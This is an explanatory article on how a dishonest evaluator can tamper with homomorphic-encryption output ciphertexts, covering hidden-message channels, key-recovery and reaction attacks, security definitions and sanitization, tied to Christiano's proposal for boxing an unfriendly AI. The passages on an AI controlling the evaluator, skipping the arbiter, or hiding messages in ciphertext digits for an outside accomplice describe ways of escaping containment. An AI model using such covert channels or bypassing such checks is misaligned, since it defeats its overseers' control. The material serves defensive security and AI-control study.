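# Malformed output ciphertexts and verifiable homomorphic computation

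## What is an output ciphertext, and who might tamper with it?

Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data it cannot read. For example, a hospital encrypts its patient records and sends them to a company with large computers. The company runs an agreed statistical program on the encrypted records and sends back an encrypted answer, which only the hospital can decrypt. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation, not just sums or short formulas. Craig Gentry proposed the first candidate scheme in 2009. Many later schemes rely on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small errors, a problem known as learning with errors (LWE).

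The company sends back the output ciphertext, which is a string of numbers. If the company is honest, these are the numbers that the agreed program produces, but the encryption doesn't force it to be honest. It could return an encryption of a different answer, numbers designed to make the hospital react in a way that reveals information, or the right answer in a form that also carries a hidden message to someone monitoring the connection. Cryptographers have two main kinds of defence. Verifiable FHE adds evidence that the company computed the agreed function, and sanitization randomizes a ciphertext so that it preserves only the message.

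The problem matters for ordinary outsourced computation and for an AI safety proposal to confine a dangerous AI by running it under homomorphic encryption.

### Keys, and who holds them

The hospital is the key holder, which generates the keys and can decrypt. The company is the evaluator, which computes on ciphertexts and returns the output without having the secret key. A gatekeeper may sit between them. This is a trusted program that also lacks the secret key but processes the evaluator's output before anyone else sees it.

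The key holder keeps a secret key for decryption and publishes a public key for encryption. Encryption is randomized, so two encryptions of the same bit look unrelated. The basic security guarantee is that no efficient procedure can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without the secret key. FHE adds a public evaluation key, which includes a bit-by-bit encryption of the secret key. The evaluator needs this to keep errors under control during a long computation. Designers have to assume that publishing it does no harm, an assumption called circular security.

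### A ciphertext in small numbers

An LWE ciphertext that hides one bit is a pair (a, b), where a is a vector and b is a single number. All arithmetic is modulo some number q, so it wraps around like a clock with q hours. The secret key is a vector s of the same length as a. To encrypt a bit m, the key holder picks a at random, draws a small error e, called the noise, and sets

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + m · (q/2) + e (mod q).

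Here ⟨a, s⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The middle term puts a 0 at the top of the clock and a 1 at the bottom.

With q = 64, s = (1, 1) and a = (13, 40), the inner product ⟨a, s⟩ is 53. The message 1 is encoded as 32. If the noise is 3, the sum is 53 + 32 + 3 = 88, which is 24 modulo 64, so the ciphertext (a, b) is ((13, 40), 24). To decrypt, the key holder computes the phase b − ⟨a, s⟩, which is 24 − 53 = −29, or 35 modulo 64. The phase is always the encoded message plus the noise, modulo q. Since 35 is closer to 32 than to 0, it rounds to the message 1.

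A ciphertext decrypts correctly if its noise has absolute value under 16, a quarter of q. With noise 17, the phase would be 49. That is 17 steps from 32 but only 15 from 64, which is the same point as 0, so the key holder would read a 0. A ciphertext is called valid if its noise is within the bound that guarantees correct decryption.

The noise may look like a nuisance, but the scheme would be worthless without it. Every ciphertext of a known message would give one exact linear equation in the entries of s, and a handful of them would yield s by schoolbook elimination. (The toy key falls anyway, since there are only 64 × 64 = 4,096 candidates. Real keys have hundreds of entries.)

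A sender who has only the public key cannot compute ⟨a, s⟩. So the public key contains a list of encryptions of zero. The sender adds up a random selection of them, which gives another encryption of zero, and then adds q/2 to the b part if the message is 1. The evaluator can perform that last addition too, on any ciphertext it likes, without knowing what is inside. Here is the toy ciphertext with a left alone and b altered:

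| b | Phase | Decrypts to | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 35 | 1 | none |
| 20 | 31 | 1 | 4 subtracted |
| 38 | 49 | 0 | 14 added, so the noise is 17 |
| 56 | 3 | 0 | 32 added, so the message flips |

None of these rows produces an error. Every pair (a, b) has a phase, and every phase rounds to a bit (with a fixed rule for the ties at 16 and 48), so decryption alone never rejects a ciphertext. Also, for any a, 31 different values of b decrypt to 1.

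A malformed ciphertext is an output that honest evaluation would not have produced. If honest evaluation would have given 24, the last three rows are malformed. A malformed ciphertext may well be valid, and the one with b = 20 even has less noise than the original.

### Noise growth and refresh

Adding two ciphertexts, entry by entry, adds their messages modulo 2. Suppose the second ciphertext is (5, 20), 55. Its phase is 55 − 25 = 30, so it encrypts 1 with noise −2. The sum of the two ciphertexts is (18, 60), 15, and its phase is 15 − 78 = −63, or 1 modulo 64. The sum decrypts to 0, which is 1 + 1 modulo 2, with noise 3 − 2 = 1.

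The errors partly cancelled there, but in general they add up. Six ciphertexts with noise 3 each sum to noise 18, which is too much. Multiplication, the other operation that arbitrary programs need, is more complicated and usually increases the noise much faster. A long computation would make the message unrecoverable unless the evaluator could reduce the noise along the way.

Gentry's method for removing noise is called refresh, or bootstrapping. Decryption is a short computation that takes s and (a, b), subtracts, and rounds. The evaluator does not know s, but its evaluation key contains an encryption of s. It can therefore run decryption under encryption, with the encrypted s as input and the old ciphertext as known data. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message. The rounding removes the old noise. The new noise comes from the evaluation key and the steps of the decryption computation,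 and designers choose parameters that keep it below a known bound.

Refresh does not correct a message that noise has already changed. Applied to the third row of the table, where the noise is 17, it gives a low-noise encryption of the wrong message, 0. The result also differs from a fresh encryption, because the evaluator computed it from the particular numbers a and b, and the new ciphertext can retain information about them. Sanitization therefore takes more than one plain refresh.

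### The cryptographic box

FHE is usually used to protect data from the computer that processes it. Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) instead proposed using FHE because the data might be dangerous to the computer and everything around it.

The post imagines a self-improving AI called Hal that nobody has reason to trust. The experimenter encrypts Hal's code and any information Hal will need, then runs Hal under encryption. Hal can write to an encrypted output channel. After some time the experimenter destroys Hal and runs a second program, the arbiter, on the encrypted output. In the original story, Hal's task is to write a new AI whose good behaviour a mechanical test can certify, and the arbiter applies that test, still under encryption. The experimenter then decrypts the arbiter's one-bit verdict. If the verdict is yes, the experimenter runs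 the certified AI under encryption and decrypts a single message from it; otherwise, nothing further happens.

The safety argument is that if Hal's execution affected the outside world in a way an efficient observer could detect, the observer could tell an encrypted run of Hal from an encrypted run of some harmless program. That would break the encryption. The argument is meant to cover heat and radio emissions as well, because the machine only handles ciphertexts.

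The argument holds only if the secret key is kept well away from the machine. Christiano warned that computations with the key leak some of it as radiation, which a sufficiently capable AI might pick up. For the "fantastically paranoid" he suggested destroying the key and keeping a crippled version that decrypts only legitimate outputs. This would also stop a curious experimenter from decrypting a rejected answer. But no existing scheme supplied such a key, and he said creating one would take a new cryptographic tool.

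Many of the objections in the comments were about the arbiter. Commenters asked how anyone could write a test for friendliness that a superintelligence could not fool. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point but defended the quarantine. He also proposed more modest uses, such as an arbiter that only reports whether the AI has found a very short program that predicts some physical data. The AI has little room to influence anyone when a problem has a unique, checkable answer, but if several answers would pass, it can exert some influence by choosing among them, and encryption cannot prevent this.

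Terrisse, another LessWrong author, took up the project in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023). Terrisse wanted to run "infinitely dangerous programs" while learning nothing about the programs or their outputs, and to do so without assuming that problems like LWE are hard, so that the box would stay secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The plan relied on a homomorphic scheme for quantum computers that supposedly offered perfect secrecy with at most a threefold slowdown.

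In *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (2024), Terrisse reported that the scheme leaks encrypted bits to the evaluator. One of its basic operations flips a target bit if a control bit is 1. The evaluator can apply that operation and check whether the ciphertext changed. If it stayed the same, the control bit was 0. A partial fix covered only a restricted set of operations, too few for arbitrary programs.

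The latest version, Terrisse's *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026), replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation. Three computers each hold a share of the dangerous program. In the simplest case, a secret number is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each computer gets one other point on the line. It takes two points to find the secret, and a single point reveals nothing about it. The computers can add and multiply shared secrets by working on their points and exchanging some masked values, which is enough to run any program. In a demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple grid-based model of computation, this ran about three times slower than the unprotected version. The safety argument is similar to Christiano's. If one of the computers blew up because the program was dangerous, its owner would have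 learned something about the program, which the protocol prevents.

The practical reason to run a homomorphic computation on someone else's computer is speed. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a LessWrong essay, put the overhead of FHE at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times ordinary computation and judged it prohibitive for training advanced AI. Those figures are probably out of date, and they depend heavily on the scheme and the workload. But an overhead anywhere in that range pushes people towards very large computers, which often belong to somebody else.

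### An AI inside the ciphertext, or an AI that handles it

In Christiano's box, an honest machine runs a publicly known interpreter, and the AI is the encrypted input. People easily confuse this with an AI that runs in the open on encrypted inputs, and one commenter on Christiano's post insisted that FHE could only provide the latter. Christiano correctly answered that a program is just an input to the interpreter of its language, so a scheme that hides inputs can also hide programs. This also means that the box depends heavily on who operates the interpreter.

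The evaluator itself may also be untrusted. This is normal in outsourcing, where the company doing the computation may be lazy, hacked or hostile. It also happens with AI if the key holder gives an AI encrypted records to analyse and the AI carries out the evaluation, or if an AI has gained control of the machine that does. Most of what made the box safe is then gone, even if the cryptography is the same as with a trusted evaluator.

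The basic argument that the AI can have no detectable effect depends on everything the AI does happening under encryption. An AI that handles the ciphertexts runs unencrypted, with access to whatever network connections and processor timings its machine offers. Encryption still hides the key holder's data from this AI, but it no longer prevents the AI from having detectable effects.

When a commenter asked what would stop the AI from getting past the arbiter, Christiano replied that he, as the experimenter, runs the AI and extracts the message, and that the AI "has no control over the message other than what it will decrypt to." This is correct if the machine is honest. Hal may decide that its answer is 1, but the evaluation algorithm determines whether b is 24 or 20. An untrusted evaluator chooses the exact values of a and b itself.

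Another commenter wondered whether the AI, given its own public key, could encrypt repeatedly until it got a ciphertext that looked like a meaningful message. Christiano answered that the randomness used for encryption must stay secret from the AI, so that it cannot predict what the ciphertexts will look like. The worry was sound. A later comment noted that with RSA, an older public-key system, it is easy to find a message whose encryption begins with a chosen string such as 001001. Keeping the randomness secret also fails as a defence against an untrusted evaluator, because the evaluator generates its own randomness and can discard as many ciphertexts as it likes before sending one.

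The arbiter's protection is also lost, which is probably the least obvious loss. The arbiter runs under encryption, so the evaluator runs it. A dishonest evaluator can skip the friendliness test, encrypt a 1 with the public key, and return that as the verdict. We also can't assume that Hal has been deleted before the arbiter starts, since the machine was supposed to do that too.

Terrisse's version has the same dependence, spread over three machines. For simplicity, the 2026 post assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and a footnote specifies that parties may pool what they know but carry out every step correctly. The original protocol, devised by David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård in the 1980s, has extra steps for parties who deviate, but Terrisse omits them. The version in the post therefore covers the case in which the AI is data but does not address an untrusted evaluator.

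A misbehaving evaluator still cannot tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, as long as it only receives ciphertexts and gets no reaction to what it sends back. This is because the standard security definition depends only on what the evaluator sees, however it behaves.

### What there is to protect

The key holder wants a correct result. The correctness property of FHE guarantees that if the evaluator runs the evaluation algorithm for a function f on encryptions of x, the output decrypts to f(x). This guarantee doesn't cover a dishonest evaluator, which can compute some other function, reuse an old answer, or flip a bit it cannot read by adding 32 to b, as in the last row of the table.

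The key holder also wants the secret key and the data to stay secret. The earlier guarantee assumes that the evaluator sees no reaction from the key holder, but in practice key holders do react. They complain about garbage output, ask for a second run, or stop responding. If the evaluator can learn from such a reaction whether a ciphertext decrypted as expected, the reaction serves as a decryption-failure oracle, and the evaluator can use it with suitably malformed ciphertexts to recover the key.

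Finally, the ciphertext should carry no hidden messages. The ciphertext with b = 20 decrypts to the same bit as the one with b = 24, so an evaluator and an accomplice could agree beforehand that an even b means yes and an odd b means no. The accomplice could then read the message without a key by seeing the ciphertext on its way to the key holder. The evaluator could also hide a message in the noise, but reading it would take the secret key. The accomplice in that case could be a program on the key holder's own computer that logs more than the decrypted bit. Even an honestly run Hal has a separate kind of influence through its choice of answer, but the arbiter at least sees that answer. The arbiter never sees the digits of the ciphertext that encrypts it, so the gatekeeper has to guard against messages hidden there.

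These aims can fail separately. An evaluator may flip the result without hiding anything in it, or compute f(x) faithfully and still signal through the parity of b. A proof that the output decrypts to f(x) would rule out the flipped result but could still allow the signal. Sanitization is meant to remove the signal, but even perfect sanitization doesn't correct a wrong result.

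## What can a deliberately malformed ciphertext carry or reveal?

A malformed ciphertext can carry a hidden message to someone other than the key holder, or cause the key holder's own decryption to leak the secret key. A hidden message needs only the spare room in the ciphertext, which is plentiful. To learn the key, the evaluator also needs some response from the key holder, and usually a great many.

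### Room for a hidden message

The toy ciphertext in the previous section had three numbers. FHEW, a software library for computing on encrypted bits, uses a vector a of length n = 500 and the modulus q = 512, so each ciphertext has 501 numbers (the 500 entries of a, plus b). Each number takes 9 bits to write down, so a ciphertext uses 501 × 9 = 4,509 bits to encrypt a single bit.

How much of this space works as a hidden channel depends on what the recipient can see:

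| Reader | What the reader sees | Most that one ciphertext can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Someone watching the connection | a and b | 4,509 bits |
| A program that uses the key and logs the phase | one number modulo 512 | 9 bits |
| Someone who learns only the decrypted message | 0 or 1 | 1 bit |

For an answer of 1,000 bits the evaluator sends 1,000 ciphertexts, so about 4.5 million bits cross the connection.

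These figures are upper limits. An evaluator that fills all 4,509 bits with its own text loses control of the answer, and the key holder would decrypt an effectively random result, because the phase depends on a key the evaluator doesn't know.

A more careful evaluator starts from the honest ciphertext and changes it slightly. FHE keys usually have small entries, often just −1, 0 and 1. With such a key, adding 1 to an entry of a moves the phase by at most 1. The evaluator can therefore overwrite the two lowest binary digits of all 500 entries, moving each entry up or down by at most 2. This gives the accomplice 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. The shifts mostly cancel out, so the phase typically moves by about 22. Decryption tolerates noise of up to 128, so the key holder almost certainly still gets the right answer.

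This trick fails if the key's entries can be any number modulo 512, because a change of 1 in a could then shift the phase by any amount. The evaluator would have to rely on b and on trial and error, adding random encryptions of zero until the digits match its message. Each extra hidden bit doubles the expected number of attempts, so thirty bits would take about a billion, which is still feasible.

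Nobody watching the connection would notice anything odd if the evaluator first encrypts its text with a password that it shares with the accomplice. The overwritten digits then look random, as the entries of *a* do in an honest ciphertext.

Honestly computed ciphertexts also carry traces of the computation that produced them. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) note in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that the noise can in principle reveal something about the computation, but they judge this too little to matter much in practice. That seems reasonable for accidental traces, but it does not rule out a leak when the evaluator sets the noise on purpose.

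### Choosing the phase without the key

An evaluator who knows nothing about s can still hide a message in the phase, b − ⟨a, s⟩, by setting every entry of a to zero. Then ⟨a, s⟩ is zero for every possible key, and the phase is b. Cryptographers call (0, b) a trivial ciphertext. With q = 512, the trivial ciphertext (0, 256) encrypts a 1 with no noise, and (0, 293) encrypts a 1 with noise 37, a value the evaluator chose.

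Trivial ciphertexts can be used honestly to bring public constants into a computation. They are a poor place to hide a message, because anyone can read the phase off b. The evaluator can hide the message by adding some of the encryptions of zero in the public key, which makes a look random and adds a little noise to the chosen phase. If that noise moves the phase by at most 8 in either direction, the evaluator can space its signals 17 apart. This gives it 30 distinguishable values, or just under 5 bits, which only someone with the key can read.

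The evaluator can also alter a ciphertext without changing the answer. Adding (0, 37) to an honest ciphertext raises the phase by 37 whatever the message is, and the result still decrypts to the correct answer as long as the total noise stays under 128.

A message in the phase holds only five bits, compared with a thousand in a, but it is harder to remove. Suppose a gatekeeper adds its own encryptions of zero to the ciphertext. This erases anything written in a, because the new a is practically random, but it adds only a little noise to the phase.

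In Christiano's box this channel matters only if the software that decrypts the verdict is careless or hostile.

### Ciphertexts that decrypt to the key

Decryption combines the ciphertext with the secret key s. In an honest ciphertext, b contains the matching ⟨a, s⟩ term, so the key cancels out and leaves the message plus noise. A dishonest evaluator can build a ciphertext in which the key does not cancel.

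In the toy scheme with q = 64, the ciphertext with a = (32, 0) and b = 0 has a phase of −32 times the first entry of the key. If that entry is even, the phase is 0 and the ciphertext decrypts to 0; if it is odd, the phase is 32 and the ciphertext decrypts to 1. Anyone who sees the decrypted bit therefore learns whether the first entry is even or odd. If the key consists of 0s and 1s, this gives the entry exactly, and 500 such queries, one per entry, give a key of FHEW's length.

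Key entries that can be any number modulo q take more queries to recover. In *On Key Recovery Attacks against Existing Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, Chenal and Tang (2014) choose an a whose only nonzero entry is a 1, then use binary search to find the value of b at which the decrypted bit changes. This gives one entry of the key. The whole key takes about n × (1 + log₂(q/2)) queries, or roughly 4,500 for n = 500 and q = 512. Writing down such a key also takes 4,500 bits, so an attack that gets one bit per query can hardly do better.

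Some schemes reveal far more in one decryption. Chenal and Tang also examined BV, a scheme that Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published in 2011. A BV ciphertext is a pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁) with coefficients modulo q, and the key s is also a polynomial. To decrypt, the key holder computes c₀ + c₁ · s modulo q, then reduces each coefficient modulo a smaller number t. The noise is always a multiple of t, so this last step removes it.

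Decrypting the BV ciphertext (0, 1) computes 0 + 1 · s, which is the key. BV writes the two parts in the opposite order from the LWE pairs above, so the 1 multiplies the key and the ciphertext isn't trivial. If t is large enough that reducing modulo t leaves the coefficients of s unchanged, a single decryption returns the entire key.

With t = 2, the same query returns only the lowest binary digit of each coefficient, so the attacker has to recover the rest one digit at a time. For example, if q = 31 and one coefficient of s is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the query returns 1 for that coefficient.

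1. The ciphertext (0, 1) returns 13 modulo 2, which is 1.
2. The attacker now wants (13 − 1)/2 = 6, whose lowest digit is the next digit of 13. Dividing by 2 modulo 31 is the same as multiplying by 16, because 2 × 16 = 32, which is 1 modulo 31. So the attacker submits (−16, 16). Decryption computes −16 + 16 × 13 = 192, which is 6 modulo 31, and returns 0.
3. The same method with division by 4 and then by 8 returns 1 and 1.

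Each query does this for all the coefficients of s at once, so the number of queries is about the number of binary digits in q, however many coefficients the key has.

The attack also works on software that people use. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) describes how a single full decryption exposes the key of BFV, a related scheme, in Microsoft's SEAL library. It advises against using homomorphic encryption wherever the evaluator might learn a decrypted result.

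Viand and colleagues point out that a key holder could easily recognise (0, 1) and refuse to decrypt it. The published evaluation keys are harder to recognise, since they contain encryptions of key material that look like any other ciphertext. In the BGV scheme, the evaluator multiplies ciphertexts using a relinearization key, which is a valid encryption of s², where s is the secret key. Viand and colleagues note that anyone who gets the relinearization key decrypted recovers s² and so learns about s.

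The encrypted key bits that the evaluator needs for refresh make an attack even easier. The evaluator can take the seventeenth encrypted bit, add an encryption of zero to disguise it, and return it as the answer. The key holder's decryption then yields the seventeenth bit of the secret key. The ciphertext is valid, so even a noise check would not detect the substitution.

Canetti, Raghuraman and colleagues observe in *Chosen-Ciphertext Secure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that a server that gets the key from one bad ciphertext can recover all of the client's data, even if the data is far longer than the key. A 500-bit key fits in 63 bytes, so if the hospital published a 63-byte result without looking at it closely, it could be publishing the key to every record it had encrypted. The evaluator can run any program on the encrypted key, so a clever one could compute a plausible report whose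 wording encodes the key instead of returning obvious gibberish.

### Learning the key from complaints

The attacks so far require someone to show the evaluator what a ciphertext decrypted to. Most key holders wouldn't do that, but they may complain when an answer is wrong, and a complaint can give the evaluator enough information for an attack.

The toy ciphertext ((13, 40), 24) encrypts 1 and has phase 35 under the key (1, 1). Suppose the evaluator adds 32 to the first entry of a and returns ((45, 40), 24). The new phase is 24 − 85 = −61, or 3 modulo 64, so the hospital reads a 0. If the first key entry had been 0, adding 32 would not have changed the phase, and the hospital would have read the correct bit. The answer is therefore wrong exactly when the first key entry is odd. If the hospital asks for a rerun, the evaluator learns that the entry is odd; otherwise, it learns that the entry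 is even.

This works only if the hospital can tell that the answer is wrong, since decryption never rejects a ciphertext. Fauzi, Hovd and Raddum (2022), in *On the IND-CCA1 Security of FHE Schemes*, explain that an oracle reporting only whether decryption worked is therefore useless against most homomorphic schemes. The attacker needs to know whether the result made sense to the client, and a request to recompute reveals this.

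The evaluator can also use complaints to measure the noise. Suppose it knows that ((13, 40), 24) encrypts 1, and that the hospital's software rounds a tie at phase 48 to 0. Adding 12 to b does no harm, but adding 13 flips the message. The evaluator concludes that the original noise was 16 − 13 = 3. It can then remove the message and the noise from b, which leaves

13s₁ + 40s₂ = 24 − 32 − 3 = 53 (mod 64).

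This is an exact equation of the kind that the noise was supposed to hide, and enough of them give the key.

Chaturvedi and colleagues turned this idea into a practical attack on FHEW and a newer library, TFHE. According to the survey *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a malicious server makes small, calculated changes to stored ciphertexts, and the unsuspecting client reports the resulting errors. The server also times its homomorphic operations to reduce the number of queries. The attack recovered a 500-bit FHEW key with 7,565 queries to the client and a 630-bit TFHE key with 19,838.

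A suspicious client might notice such an attack in its logs, because the server keeps one part of a ciphertext fixed and varies the other. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, have since found an attack without this pattern against CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that is popular for machine learning. A CKKS ciphertext holds a long list of numbers, and the client checks whether all of them lie within an expected range, such as −1 to 1. The server learns only whether the client accepted the list.

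The attack begins with the public key, which is itself a pair (a, b) with b = a · s + e. If the server subtracts a large number Δ from a, the phase becomes

b − (a − Δ) · s = Δ · s + e.

The result is an encryption of the secret key s, made entirely from public material. Many CKKS deployments publish rotation keys so that evaluators can rearrange encrypted lists, and the server uses these keys to move each coefficient of s to its own place in the list. It then builds a query, a ciphertext that passes the client's check only if one chosen coefficient has a guessed value. It adds a fresh encryption of zero so that no two queries look related, and it can also add the query to an honest result.

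If a key's coefficients are chosen at random from −1, 0 and 1, the server needs one query per coefficient to learn whether it is zero, and a second to learn the sign of each non-zero coefficient. Bian and colleagues ran the attack in Lattigo, an FHE library, and recovered the key in every case they tested. With 4,096 coefficients, the attack took 6,832 queries on average and about 30 seconds. With 65,536 coefficients, it took 109,232 queries and under two and a half hours. Some deployments use keys that are mostly zeros because such keys make refresh faster. Recovering a key with only 32 non-zero coefficients out of 4,096 took 338 queries and 0.4 seconds of further calculation.

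These query counts can't be reduced much further. A yes-or-no reply conveys at most one bit, and a random key of 4,096 such coefficients contains 4,096 × log₂ 3, or about 6,492, bits. The attack uses only 5% more queries than that.

The practical risk depends on the client. The server needs the right rotation keys, which not every CKKS deployment publishes. The client must decrypt whatever the server sends, check the result, and then respond to a pass or a failure in visibly different ways. It must also tolerate many failures. In the first pass over a random key, about two thirds of the queries would fail the check, because about two thirds of the coefficients are nonzero. A hospital that requests one statistic a month would notice long before the server recovered much of the key. An automated service that silently retries thousands of times a day might not, although Bian and colleagues say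 that it could still detect the attack by counting queries or rejections for each key.

### What the standard definitions cover

None of these attacks breaks the basic security guarantee of FHE, which is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). Cryptographers define it with a game in which the attacker gets the public key, chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than a coin toss. Nobody decrypts anything for the attacker in this game, so IND-CPA security does not rule out attacks that depend on decryption.

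IND-CCA2 is the strongest of the standard notions. It lets the attacker have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted, both before and after it receives the challenge. The only ciphertext it may not submit is the challenge itself. (CCA stands for chosen-ciphertext attack.)

No homomorphic scheme can meet this standard. Suppose the challenge is ((13, 40), 24). The attacker adds 32 to b and submits ((13, 40), 56), which is allowed because it differs from the challenge. It decrypts to 0, so the challenge must have encrypted 1. The attack works because the scheme is malleable, meaning anyone can alter a ciphertext so that the message changes predictably. Computing on encrypted data requires this property.

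IND-CCA1 is a weaker standard, in which the attacker can have ciphertexts decrypted only before it sees the challenge. Altering the challenge doesn't help, because the attacker can't have the result decrypted. Some homomorphic schemes meet this standard. Canetti and colleagues give the example of a simplified version of the Cramer–Shoup scheme, which can add encrypted values but not run arbitrary programs on them.

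FHE schemes that refresh ciphertexts by bootstrapping publish an encryption of the secret key. In a lunchtime (CCA1) attack, the attacker submits this encryption to the decryption oracle before receiving the challenge ciphertext, learns the secret key, and then uses it to decrypt the challenge. No choice of parameters prevents this. The evaluation keys that some schemes use for multiplication have the same weakness.

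Fauzi and colleagues therefore asked whether schemes would be safe without any such published keys. They reviewed all the acknowledged schemes and found that decryption queries still recover the secret key in every one. Two attempts to prevent this failed. Loftus and colleagues designed a scheme to be IND-CCA1 secure, but later work broke its underlying mathematical problem, so it no longer meets even IND-CPA. Li, Galbraith and Ma used a new random combination of several secret keys for each decryption so that the leaked bits could not be combined, but Fauzi and colleagues found a way to recover the keys.

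IND-CCA1 security is possible for FHE, however. Canetti and colleagues gave several constructions, including one that attaches to each ciphertext a succinct proof that it is well formed. Okada and Fukushima conclude in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that only one of the constructions allows computations of unlimited length. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that is still far from practical. When Fauzi and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had put any of the general constructions into concrete form. *SoK* also covers funcCPA, a weaker security notion that sanitization can help to achieve.

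Even an IND-CCA1 scheme could be vulnerable if the client reveals when decryption fails. The definition assumes that the attacker loses access to decryption before receiving the challenge ciphertext, but a real client keeps reacting after it has sent its data. Fauzi and colleagues cite a result by Loftus and colleagues in which an attacker can break an IND-CCA1 secure scheme by learning, after the challenge, which ciphertexts decrypt properly.

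Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio proposed another notion, IND-CPA-D, for approximate schemes such as CKKS. It lets the attacker see decrypted results, but only for ciphertexts produced by honest encryption and evaluation. If a scheme is exact and its decryptions never fail, these results give the attacker nothing new, because it can compute them itself. A decrypted CKKS result still contains some noise. An attacker who knows the true answer can subtract that answer from the result to obtain the noise, then form the same kind of exact equation as in the FHEW attack. Li and Micciancio recovered CKKS keys this way.

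IND-CPA-D does not cover malformed ciphertexts. A deployment could use a scheme that meets this definition and still lose its key to the attack by Bian and colleagues, which uses queries that no honest evaluator would produce. To rely on IND-CPA-D, the key holder would first have to ensure that it decrypts only honestly produced ciphertexts.

### One answer or many

The number of reactions limits what any of these attacks can achieve. Suppose an attacker who gets no reactions finds the key with probability at most p. This attacker could still run an attack that needs k yes-or-no reactions from the key holder by guessing them, and all k guesses would be correct with probability 1/2ᵏ. So an attack that uses k reactions can succeed with probability at most 2ᵏ × p, whatever ciphertexts it sends. If p is 2⁻¹²⁸, ten reactions raise the limit to 2⁻¹¹⁸, which is still negligible. The key-recovery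 attacks above use hundreds or thousands of reactions, which raises the limit above 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

This makes Christiano's box much safer than a cloud service in one respect. The experimenter decrypts a one-bit verdict, destroys the machine and sends nothing back. A malicious evaluator could return an encrypted key bit as the verdict, but that would reveal at most one bit of the key. The experimenter should worry much more that the verdict is false, or that someone outside has read a message hidden in the ciphertext.

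Even a single answer can leak the decryption key if it is long enough. After a favourable verdict, Christiano's experimenter decrypts a message from the certified AI. If a dishonest evaluator fills that message with key bits and the experimenter passes it on, anyone who kept a copy of the encrypted AI could decrypt the AI and run it unencrypted. So the box has to limit how much the experimenter decrypts and who sees it, as well as how often the evaluator gets a reply.

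The key holder's data is also easier to steal than its key. The evaluator can compute, under encryption, whether a patient has a particular illness, and return garbage if so and the correct answer if not. A single complaint then reveals the diagnosis. The limit of 2ᵏ × p gives no protection here, because the evaluator can already guess a yes-or-no fact with a probability of about one half.

People disagree about how far key holders can avoid reacting. Viand and colleagues consider it frequently impossible, since most applications involve repeated queries. They also say that efficient applications leave little spare room for noise, so almost any oversized input from the server can cause a failure. Bian and colleagues note that their attack fails if nothing the server can see depends on the result of the client's check. This is realistic for a hospital that sends a fixed batch of jobs every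 night and handles bad results privately, but much harder for an interactive service, where a user who gets nonsense will probably try again.

A key holder that cannot hide its reactions can at least use a new, independent key for each job. The server then cannot combine reactions from different jobs, so a short job reveals very little about the key. The data doesn't get the same protection, because if the hospital encrypts the same records again under each new key, the server can use each job to ask about another patient.

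## Does sanitization hold for ciphertexts that nobody computed honestly?

Sanitization mostly holds for these ciphertexts. The standard method covers every possible ciphertext, including one that a hostile evaluator assembled by hand, so a gatekeeper can use it to erase messages hidden in the vector a or in the noise. However, the keys must be generated honestly, and the refresh step must practically never fail, which the original FHEW parameters don't ensure. Sanitization also keeps the message the evaluator chose, so it doesn't correct a wrong answer.

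### A definition that covers every pair

Ducas and Stehle (2016), in *Sanitization of FHE Ciphertexts*, define a sanitization algorithm as a randomized procedure, Sanitize, that turns a public key pk and a ciphertext c into another ciphertext. It doesn't use the secret key sk, so a gatekeeper can run it. Let C be the set of all ciphertexts and λ the security level, typically 128. The algorithm has to meet two conditions:

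- For all but a negligible fraction of key pairs, every c in C satisfies Dec(sk, Sanitize(pk, c)) = Dec(sk, c). This is message preservation.
- For all but a fraction 2^−λ of key pairs, every c and c′ in C that decrypt to the same message satisfy Δ(Sanitize(pk, c), Sanitize(pk, c′)) ≤ 2^−λ, even given pk and sk.

Δ is the statistical distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible outcome. Identical distributions have distance 0, and distributions with no outcome in common have distance 1. If an output came from one of two equally likely ciphertexts, someone who sees it can guess which one correctly with probability at most 1/2 + Δ/2, however much computing power they have.

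The words "given pk and sk" mean that the observer may hold the secret key, so the definition also covers messages hidden in the phase.

The definition is useful against a dishonest evaluator because it covers every pair c, c′ in C that decrypts to the same message, whereas the correctness property of FHE covers only ciphertexts produced by the evaluation algorithm. In the toy scheme, ((13, 40), 24), the altered version with b = 20, and the trivial ciphertext ((0, 0), 32) all decrypt to 1, so after sanitization nobody can tell which of them went in. Suppose an evaluator encodes 1,000 hidden bits by choosing at random among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions of the right answer. An accomplice who sees the sanitized ciphertext can identify the chosen version with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ + 2⁻¹²⁸. The definition also fixes the keys before considering all ciphertexts, so the guarantee holds even if the evaluator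 studies the public key for as long as it likes before choosing c.

All this assumes that the gatekeeper runs Sanitize and draws the random numbers. An evaluator that sanitizes its own output can repeat the procedure until the result has the digits it wants.

### One flood or many washes

Before 2016, the only known way to sanitize ciphertexts was noise flooding. Suppose honest evaluation in the toy scheme always leaves noise between −1 and 1. The gatekeeper adds an encryption of zero with much larger noise, drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. A ciphertext that had noise 1 now has noise between −9 and 11, and one that had noise −1 now has noise between −11 and 9. The ranges share 19 of their 21 values, so the distance is 2/21, or about 0.1.

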